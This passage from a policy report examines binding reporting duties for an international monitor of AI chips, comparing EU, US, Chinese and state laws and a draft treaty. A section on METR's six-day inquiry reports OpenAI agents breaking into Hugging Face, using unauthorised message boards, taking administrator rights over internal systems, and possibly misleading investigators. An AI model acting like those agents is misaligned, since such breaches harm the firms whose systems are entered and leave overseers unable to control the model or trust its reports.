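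New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws are mainly about what models do, so neither would help count chips. A cloud provider that only rents out computing power has nothing to report under them. Their fines are also small for the developers they cover. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for California's quarterly reporting duty, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's 3%.

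### China's filings

Chinese rules give the government information about both AI services and the sites that run them, though different offices collect it. Since 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing is due within ten working days of launch and includes the type of algorithm, its use and the company's own assessment of it. When officials inspect a service, the company must also explain the source and amount of its training data and how the algorithm works. This duty resembles the EU's Article 91, but the Chinese rules mainly concern the content that services provide to the public. A laboratory doesn't have to file under them if it trains a model but never releases it.

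Data-centre operators in China need a telecommunications licence and must report annually to the authorities that issue it. The Energy Conservation Law also requires any organisation that uses the energy equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year to report its consumption to the local energy authorities. At the usual conversion rate, that equals a constant 9 megawatts of electricity, enough for roughly 6,000 H100-generation chips. In the 2018 version of the law, the fine for failing to correct a missing or false report was only 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $7,000).

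The small size of the fine is probably a poor guide to how many companies comply. A data centre operator in China needs the government's approval to build, connect to the grid and keep its licence, so it has good reason not to risk these by failing to file a form. The government could therefore make a fairly good list of large AI sites if its offices combined their files. An outside monitor would see none of this information without Beijing's consent.

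### Where the reports end up

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Makers of general-purpose models | Set in each request | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | 15 May each year | EU database | Set by each member state |
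| US export controls | Chip exporters and some foreign data centres | Before shipment, or twice a year | Commerce Department | Twice the transaction's value; 20 years in prison |
| California's AI law | Developers of the largest models | 15 days after an incident | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York's AI law, from January 2027 | Large developers | 72 hours after an incident | New York State | $3 million for a repeat violation |
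| China's algorithm rules | Public AI services | Ten working days after launch | Cyberspace Administration | 100,000 yuan |
| China's Energy Conservation Law | Large energy users | Yearly | Energy authorities | 50,000 yuan |

None of these rules requires a company's report to be passed on to an international body. The European Commission is the closest thing to such a body, because it acts for 27 countries and writes directly to companies on other continents. The OPCW, by contrast, has to go through national authorities to reach chemical factories. The Commission's approach works because EU law applies directly in member states and because the companies want European customers. A monitor that couldn't shut companies out of a market would have less leverage over them.

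The EU AI Act's confidentiality article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries if they have an agreement that guarantees its secrecy. Like the EU's sanctions rules, the article permits this sharing but doesn't require it. It mentions the authorities of "third countries", so a new international monitor would probably need a change in the law or its own treaty.

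International bodies receive only information that is voluntary or very general. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published AI developers' reports on how they manage risks, but developers choose whether to take part and nobody checks their answers. Governments also send trade figures to a United Nations database, but AI chips share product codes there with many other electronics. According to Uuk, the EU is now pursuing global rules on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The signatories of the open letter want the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

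### METR's six days at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face also led to a voluntary inquiry. OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine what OpenAI's agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

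The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They obtained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and few companies have given a UN panel comparable access.

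OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the inquiry. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. They excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, whether there had been similar incidents and how good the planned remedies were.

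METR could not question the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI because they couldn't take it directly from the company's systems. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so METR could not tell from them how much activity the search had missed.

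To address part of this problem, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. The results suggested that the agents in their final collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. This was a good test of whether the message records matched the transcripts, but both came from OpenAI. The message records also dated from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

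With so much text to read in six days, the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed at most 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators kept the right to describe the general terms of their access. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

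METR admits that the need for goodwill affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, because its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their findings. Niederberger's argument about investigators who depend on the people they question fits this case rather well. The European Commission was in a different position when it wrote to OpenAI in the autumn. It asked how many incidents there had been and what the company had changed in response, both of which METR had agreed to leave out.

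## What would a binding duty add, and what would it still miss?

A binding duty to provide information would get an AI monitor far more answers than a UN panel gets, and many of them would arrive before anyone was under suspicion. The monitor could list most of the world's AI chips and ask about the gaps. It would still need inspectors and technical checks to find undeclared chips and to learn what the declared ones were computing.

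### Three ways to ask for the same record

Suppose the monitor wants to know what a reseller did with 500 AI chips. It could ask the reseller by letter, as a panel does. It could get the reseller's figures from a national authority, as the OPCW does with chemical plants. Or a treaty could make the reseller report directly to the monitor, much as model makers must answer the European Commission.

| Design | Who can punish silence | How fast the records arrive | Where a government can block them |
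|---|---|---|---|
| Letters a firm may ignore | Nobody | About four weeks per letter, or never | It can discourage a reply, or reply in the firm's place |
| Reports through a national authority | The firm's own government | On fixed dates, once officials have processed them | It can fail to pass or enforce the law, or hold back or alter the reports |
| Reports straight to the monitor | National courts, or the monitor if the treaty lets it impose penalties | On fixed dates, with no wait for officials | It can forbid firms to report, or refuse to enforce penalties |

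Governments would probably find it easiest to accept a duty to report to national authorities, because their own officials would stay in charge. But a government hiding chips would then handle every report about them. If firms reported straight to the monitor, it would avoid that problem but still depend on governments to change their laws. The three Chinese banks in the North Korea case defied an American court when their home law forbade them to comply, and a chip reseller in the same position might well do the same. Each member state would therefore have to change its law to both permit and require firms to report.

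A mixed design looks better than either. The firm would send one report to the monitor and the national authority at the same time, and the authority would impose any penalties. A government that wanted to falsify the figures would then have to pressure the company before it filed, which would involve more people who might reveal it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on national authorities. Owners would declare their chips to these authorities, and each government would send a combined register to the coalition that runs the treaty. Domestic officials would also get the full sales records for chips already in use, while international inspectors might only spot-check samples. With only samples, a monitor could catch some false declarations but could not fully compare the chips sold in a country with those declared there.

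### Reports and follow-up questions

The monitor needs both routine reports and follow-up questions. In routine reports, every firm gives the same kinds of facts on a fixed date, whether or not the monitor suspects anyone. In a follow-up question, the monitor asks one firm for a particular record, such as the invoice for those 500 chips. In the invented country with 15,000 missing chips, routine reports would reveal the gap, but the monitor might have to question a reseller to learn that one small cloud company had bought 5,000 of them.

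Questions are easier to abuse, because they single out one firm and could help a rival learn who that firm's customers are. The limits that the Yugoslavia tribunal put on its orders for documents would suit the monitor well. A firm should also be able to take its objections to a judge before answering.

Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for answering questions, but only when one government questions another. A government that receives a complaint from another must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation isn't good enough, the complaining government can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

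That decision needs the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Under the draft, either could stop an inspection on its own territory, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can stop a panel. A refusal would look suspicious, and both governments could also rely on their intelligence agencies, but the inspectors still couldn't enter the site. The right to question the company directly would give the monitor another way to investigate.

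### The terms of a workable duty

The table sets out one possible duty beside the draft treaty's terms. The thresholds are suggestions and would need testing.

| Term | A workable duty | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Vendors, server makers, resellers and cloud providers, plus anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents at linked sites | Governments, using declarations from owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents |
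| Events that trigger a report | Sale, installation, move, loss or scrapping of chips; a customer's use of 10,000 chip-hours in a quarter | Any planned transfer of chips; any training run above 10²² calculations |
| Deadlines | Quarterly; 14 days before a large transfer; 72 hours after a loss; 10 days to answer a question | 120 days for the first register, then every 90 days; 14 days before a transfer |
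| Records | Kept until five years after a chip's certified destruction | Custody records for transfers, if the coalition asks |
| Audit | Random visits and serial-number checks | Continuous on-site checks of declared sites |
| Penalty | 3% of turnover or twice the chips' value, whichever is higher, and no new chips | For governments: more monitoring, surrender of hardware or sanctions |
| Secrets | No model code or customer data in routine reports | Confidentiality rules, but the US and China receive everything |

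The draft treaty goes much further than a reporting duty. The coalition would have to approve each transfer of chips in advance. For a training run above 10²² calculations, a government would have to show the coalition all the code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A monitor that only collected reports would know much less about the work, but companies would also have much less to fear from it.

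Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a duty that starts at that number of chips would affect very few private individuals. The threshold for cloud customers has to be low enough to catch people who split their work between providers. The draft treaty would ban further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ calculations, which takes about 28,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a reporting threshold of 10,000 chip-hours, a customer would need at least three providers to hide a run of that size. Hiding a full run of 10²⁴ calculations within one quarter would take about 28 providers.

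Owners could also split their chips between buildings, but a recent American rule deals with this well. Chinese companies could generally rent American chips abroad until the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. The rule's threshold is about 760 H100 chips, based on the performance figure that Scher and colleagues use for an H100. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by spreading a connected system over several sites.

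The retention period is long because of the shell companies in the North Korea cases, one of which existed for only 16 months. A firm would have to hand its records to the national authority before closing. Current American rules are much looser. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that general export record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs, although foreign data centres with advance approval must keep these logs.

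Audits have to be unpredictable. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version of the bill a US House committee passed in March allows "periodic" audits, and that a firm that knows the date can move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training and calls the post lightly researched, but the objection is sound. The monitor would also need enough auditors. The US export bureau is short of staff and money, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors, though no system for doing so exists yet.

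A fine alone would not deter a front company that can dissolve overnight, so the penalty includes a ban on new chips. The ban would also worry a large cloud provider more than most fines would, because its business depends on buying newer chips every year.

### What the monitor would gain

A binding duty would mean fewer missing answers. At the Libya panel's latest company reply rate of 56%, an investigator would complete only about 10 of every 100 traces that need four answers in a row. If each firm had a 95% chance of answering, the investigator would complete about 81 (0.95⁴).

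The real gain may well be smaller, because the 95% chance of an answer is an assumption. Only three-quarters of the states that filed chemical declarations for 2024 did so on time, and little more than a third of the data centres reported at all in the first round of the EU's energy reporting. Some answers will also be useless. If one in five were, the chance of a useful answer would fall to 76%, and the investigator would complete only about 33 traces in 100.

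The average reply rate also doesn't show which firms are lying. Suppose that half the shipments under investigation are innocent, and that firms handling those answer 99% of the time. Smugglers handle the other half and answer 91% of the time, but half of their answers are false. The average reply rate is 95%, yet the investigator would get four true answers for about 96% of the innocent shipments and only 4% of the smugglers'. That 4% is higher than the 0.2% in the similar example with voluntary letters, but still very low.

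Routine reports could improve on these figures, because the monitor would no longer have to learn each firm's name from the previous firm in the chain. A batch of chips might pass from a vendor to a distributor, an importer and a data-centre operator. If both sides must report every sale, the monitor loses track only when a buyer and seller both fail to file. If 95% of firms file, and each firm's failure is independent of the others', the monitor could follow the whole route about 99% of the time. Even if only 56% file, it could do so about 59% of the time. Smugglers would be harder to follow than these estimates, because a seller and buyer working together would both leave out the same sale.

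The reports would also give the monitor a baseline. A panel usually writes to a firm after something has gone wrong, when the firm can fit its answer to the accusation. A firm that has filed figures every quarter can't easily change its account, and an innocent one can point to old filings in its defence. The reports would also help inspectors, who, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a list of which chips should be there.

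Standard forms would make the records comparable. Some of the Libya panel's requests have gone unanswered, while one drew a 556-page response that someone had to read. A form with a serial number, model, seller, buyer, shipping date and arrival date would let software match the two sides of a sale. Recording both dates would avoid some of the mismatches found in chemical declarations. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the checking of export papers.

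A binding duty would give honest firms legal protection. A cloud provider that volunteers a customer's name runs much the same legal risk as a bank that answers a panel. If the law requires the disclosure, the provider has a good defence, at least in its home country. A provider with customers in several countries would need all those countries to recognise the duty, or it could face conflicting orders, as the Chinese banks did.

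A binding duty would also make silence a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that inspectors could presume the refusal hides a substantive one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The monitor could then stop a firm's chip deliveries without first proving where the missing chips went. It should send the firm a reminder before doing so, because a small firm may just have missed the deadline.

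### Won't guilty firms just lie?

Some companies would deceive inspectors despite a binding duty, and prosecutors' account of the Supermicro case suggests how much trouble they might take. According to Fortune (2026), the US Justice Department says cameras filmed two of those involved using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the boxes of dummy servers. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. The dummies were meant to pass an inspection, and the defendants allegedly used them again to fool a Commerce Department audit. Avellar and Grunewald report that the indictment also accuses one defendant of posing as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

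A reporting duty would make this kind of fraud harder to sustain, though it would not prevent it, because the false figures would have to match the filings of the vendor, the server maker and the data centre's landlord. A false filing would also be a separate offence, probably easier to prove than the smuggling.

### What about uncooperative governments?

A country outside the treaty would have no duty to report anything. Scher and colleagues propose that members normally refuse to sell such countries AI chips or the machines that make them. This could work fairly well for new chips because so few firms make them. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under a special arrangement and could do the same for chips. The approach would fail if the United States or China stayed out, because American companies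 design most of the world's AI chips and China is building its own chip industry.

A member government might also shield its own companies. Foreign vendors' reports would reveal any chips those companies bought abroad, but no foreign firm would have a record of chips made in a domestic factory. The draft treaty therefore puts monitors into chip production, from the processor and its memory to the finished server, and halts production at any factory that can't be monitored. A reporting duty is weaker, and a determined government with its own chip factories could probably get around it.

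### Secrets, targets and small firms

Companies would worry about revealing their customer lists, and governments about revealing their data centres. Under the draft treaty, a country may use sabotage or military force as a last resort to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable, so a government that files a register would be giving possible enemies a list of targets. The coalition's staff must also pass everything they receive to Washington and Beijing, so two foreign governments would see a French cloud company's figures.

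Careful design can reduce these risks. Cloud providers could replace each customer's name with a code that is the same at every provider. The monitor could then add up a customer's use across providers and ask for the name only when it had a reason. Military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, as the draft treaty allows. Declaring the largest sites reveals little, because satellites can already see them. Declaring smaller sites is riskier, and a government might reasonably refuse to give their exact addresses unless its rivals did the same.

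The paperwork would burden small operators most. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that can draw at least 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, though many of them contain no AI chips. Only 335 to 1,325 exceed 10 megawatts. New York's AI safety law exempts small firms by covering only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

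Exempting companies with low revenue would be a mistake, because a new front company may have almost none. A better option would be a shorter form for small sites, listing each chip's serial number, location and owner and updated only when something changes. Operators with 16 chips or fewer would file nothing, but vendors would still report sales to them.

### Would the vendors do it voluntarily?

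Nvidia argues that its own checks already work. In one case, American prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's response that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it. Because there are so few vendors, a voluntary agreement could also start much sooner than a treaty, and the companies have reputations to protect.

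Such an agreement would be worth having, but it would cover only the first sale well. Avellar and Grunewald write that a handful of large distributors sell mostly to many small resellers around the world, and a promise by Nvidia wouldn't bind any of them. The Thailand case shows only that the checks stopped some smugglers. Chips worth far more allegedly got through in the Supermicro case, where Nvidia's customer was a well-known American company.

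Rival governments would also find voluntary figures hard to trust. Scher and colleagues expect that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips if owners could choose whether to submit theirs. A voluntary scheme might satisfy a regulator that wants better statistics, but it would probably not persuade a government to hold back its own AI development.

### Chips that nobody reports

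No reporting duty can reveal chips whose owners stay silent and whose sales records are lost. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that nobody could trace roughly a million H100-equivalents of AI chips to an owner. Most of these may be legal, but even a small fraction of them would far exceed the draft treaty's threshold of 16.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, even if vendors sell so many new chips that older ones soon make up a small share of the world's total. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in a little over a day. Governments could reduce the number of unmonitored chips by buying old ones or offering cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored buildings. These offers would appeal to a university with spare equipment, but hardly to a secret military project.

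The threshold would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability to about a third of the previous year's amount each year. If that continued, after two years the monitor would have to track groups of two chips to get the protection that a threshold of 16 chips gives now. Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research to slow this down, which is far more controversial than asking firms for records.

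### Where the monitor needs inspectors or instruments

| Gap | Why reports miss it | Checks that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in an undeclared building | Nobody files | Satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers, challenge inspections |
| A declared chip that has left | The owner files the old list again | Random visits, return requests, signal timing |
| Chips diverted in transit | Seller and buyer may be working together | Inspectors who observe the transfer |
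| The work a declared chip is doing | The provider may not know, or may lie | Network recorders, limits on connections, repeat runs of declared work |

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of export document checks as low, and that of on-site inspections, return requests and signal timing as high. This somewhat understates the value of documents, since the other methods depend on records of which chips should be where.

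Under a return request, the monitor would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office for examination. If a firm had secretly sold 100 of its 1,000 chips, a request for 20 would have about an 88% chance of including a missing one. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% of them a year in one study. That seems right for a company with 100,000 chips. For the firm with 1,000, sending in 20 would equal more than four years of ordinary replacements, so the monitor would need to lend it spares.

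Signal timing is cheaper for owners. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that a worldwide network of servers to time chips' replies would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. But a chip can reply only after someone has installed and connected it, so the method can't detect a diversion from a ship or a warehouse. An inspector who suspects that a server is a dummy can use a simpler version of this check by switching the chip on and having it prove its identity with its built-in key.

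Checking what chips are doing is harder, and most of the tools are still designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic on the cable connecting a data centre to the outside world, in a way that both the operator and the inspectors could trust. Someone would then have to compare the recording with the work the operator had declared.

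Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a model together. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It would not be enough for the draft treaty, though, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach the treaty's limit in about three months.

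All these methods apply only to chips the monitor already knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects large clusters to be known under an agreement, but not necessarily small secret data centres, where people could develop better training methods and use them. Satellites don't solve this problem. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

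The IAEA's nuclear inspectors missed things in Iraq for a similar reason. Avellar and Grunewald recount that in the 1980s the inspectors relied heavily on checks at particular facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect a secret weapons programme. The agency then began to draw on a much wider range of information about each country. For an AI monitor, that would include information from the people who build and run data centres. The draft treaty would offer them asylum if they reported a hidden site, and would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting it.
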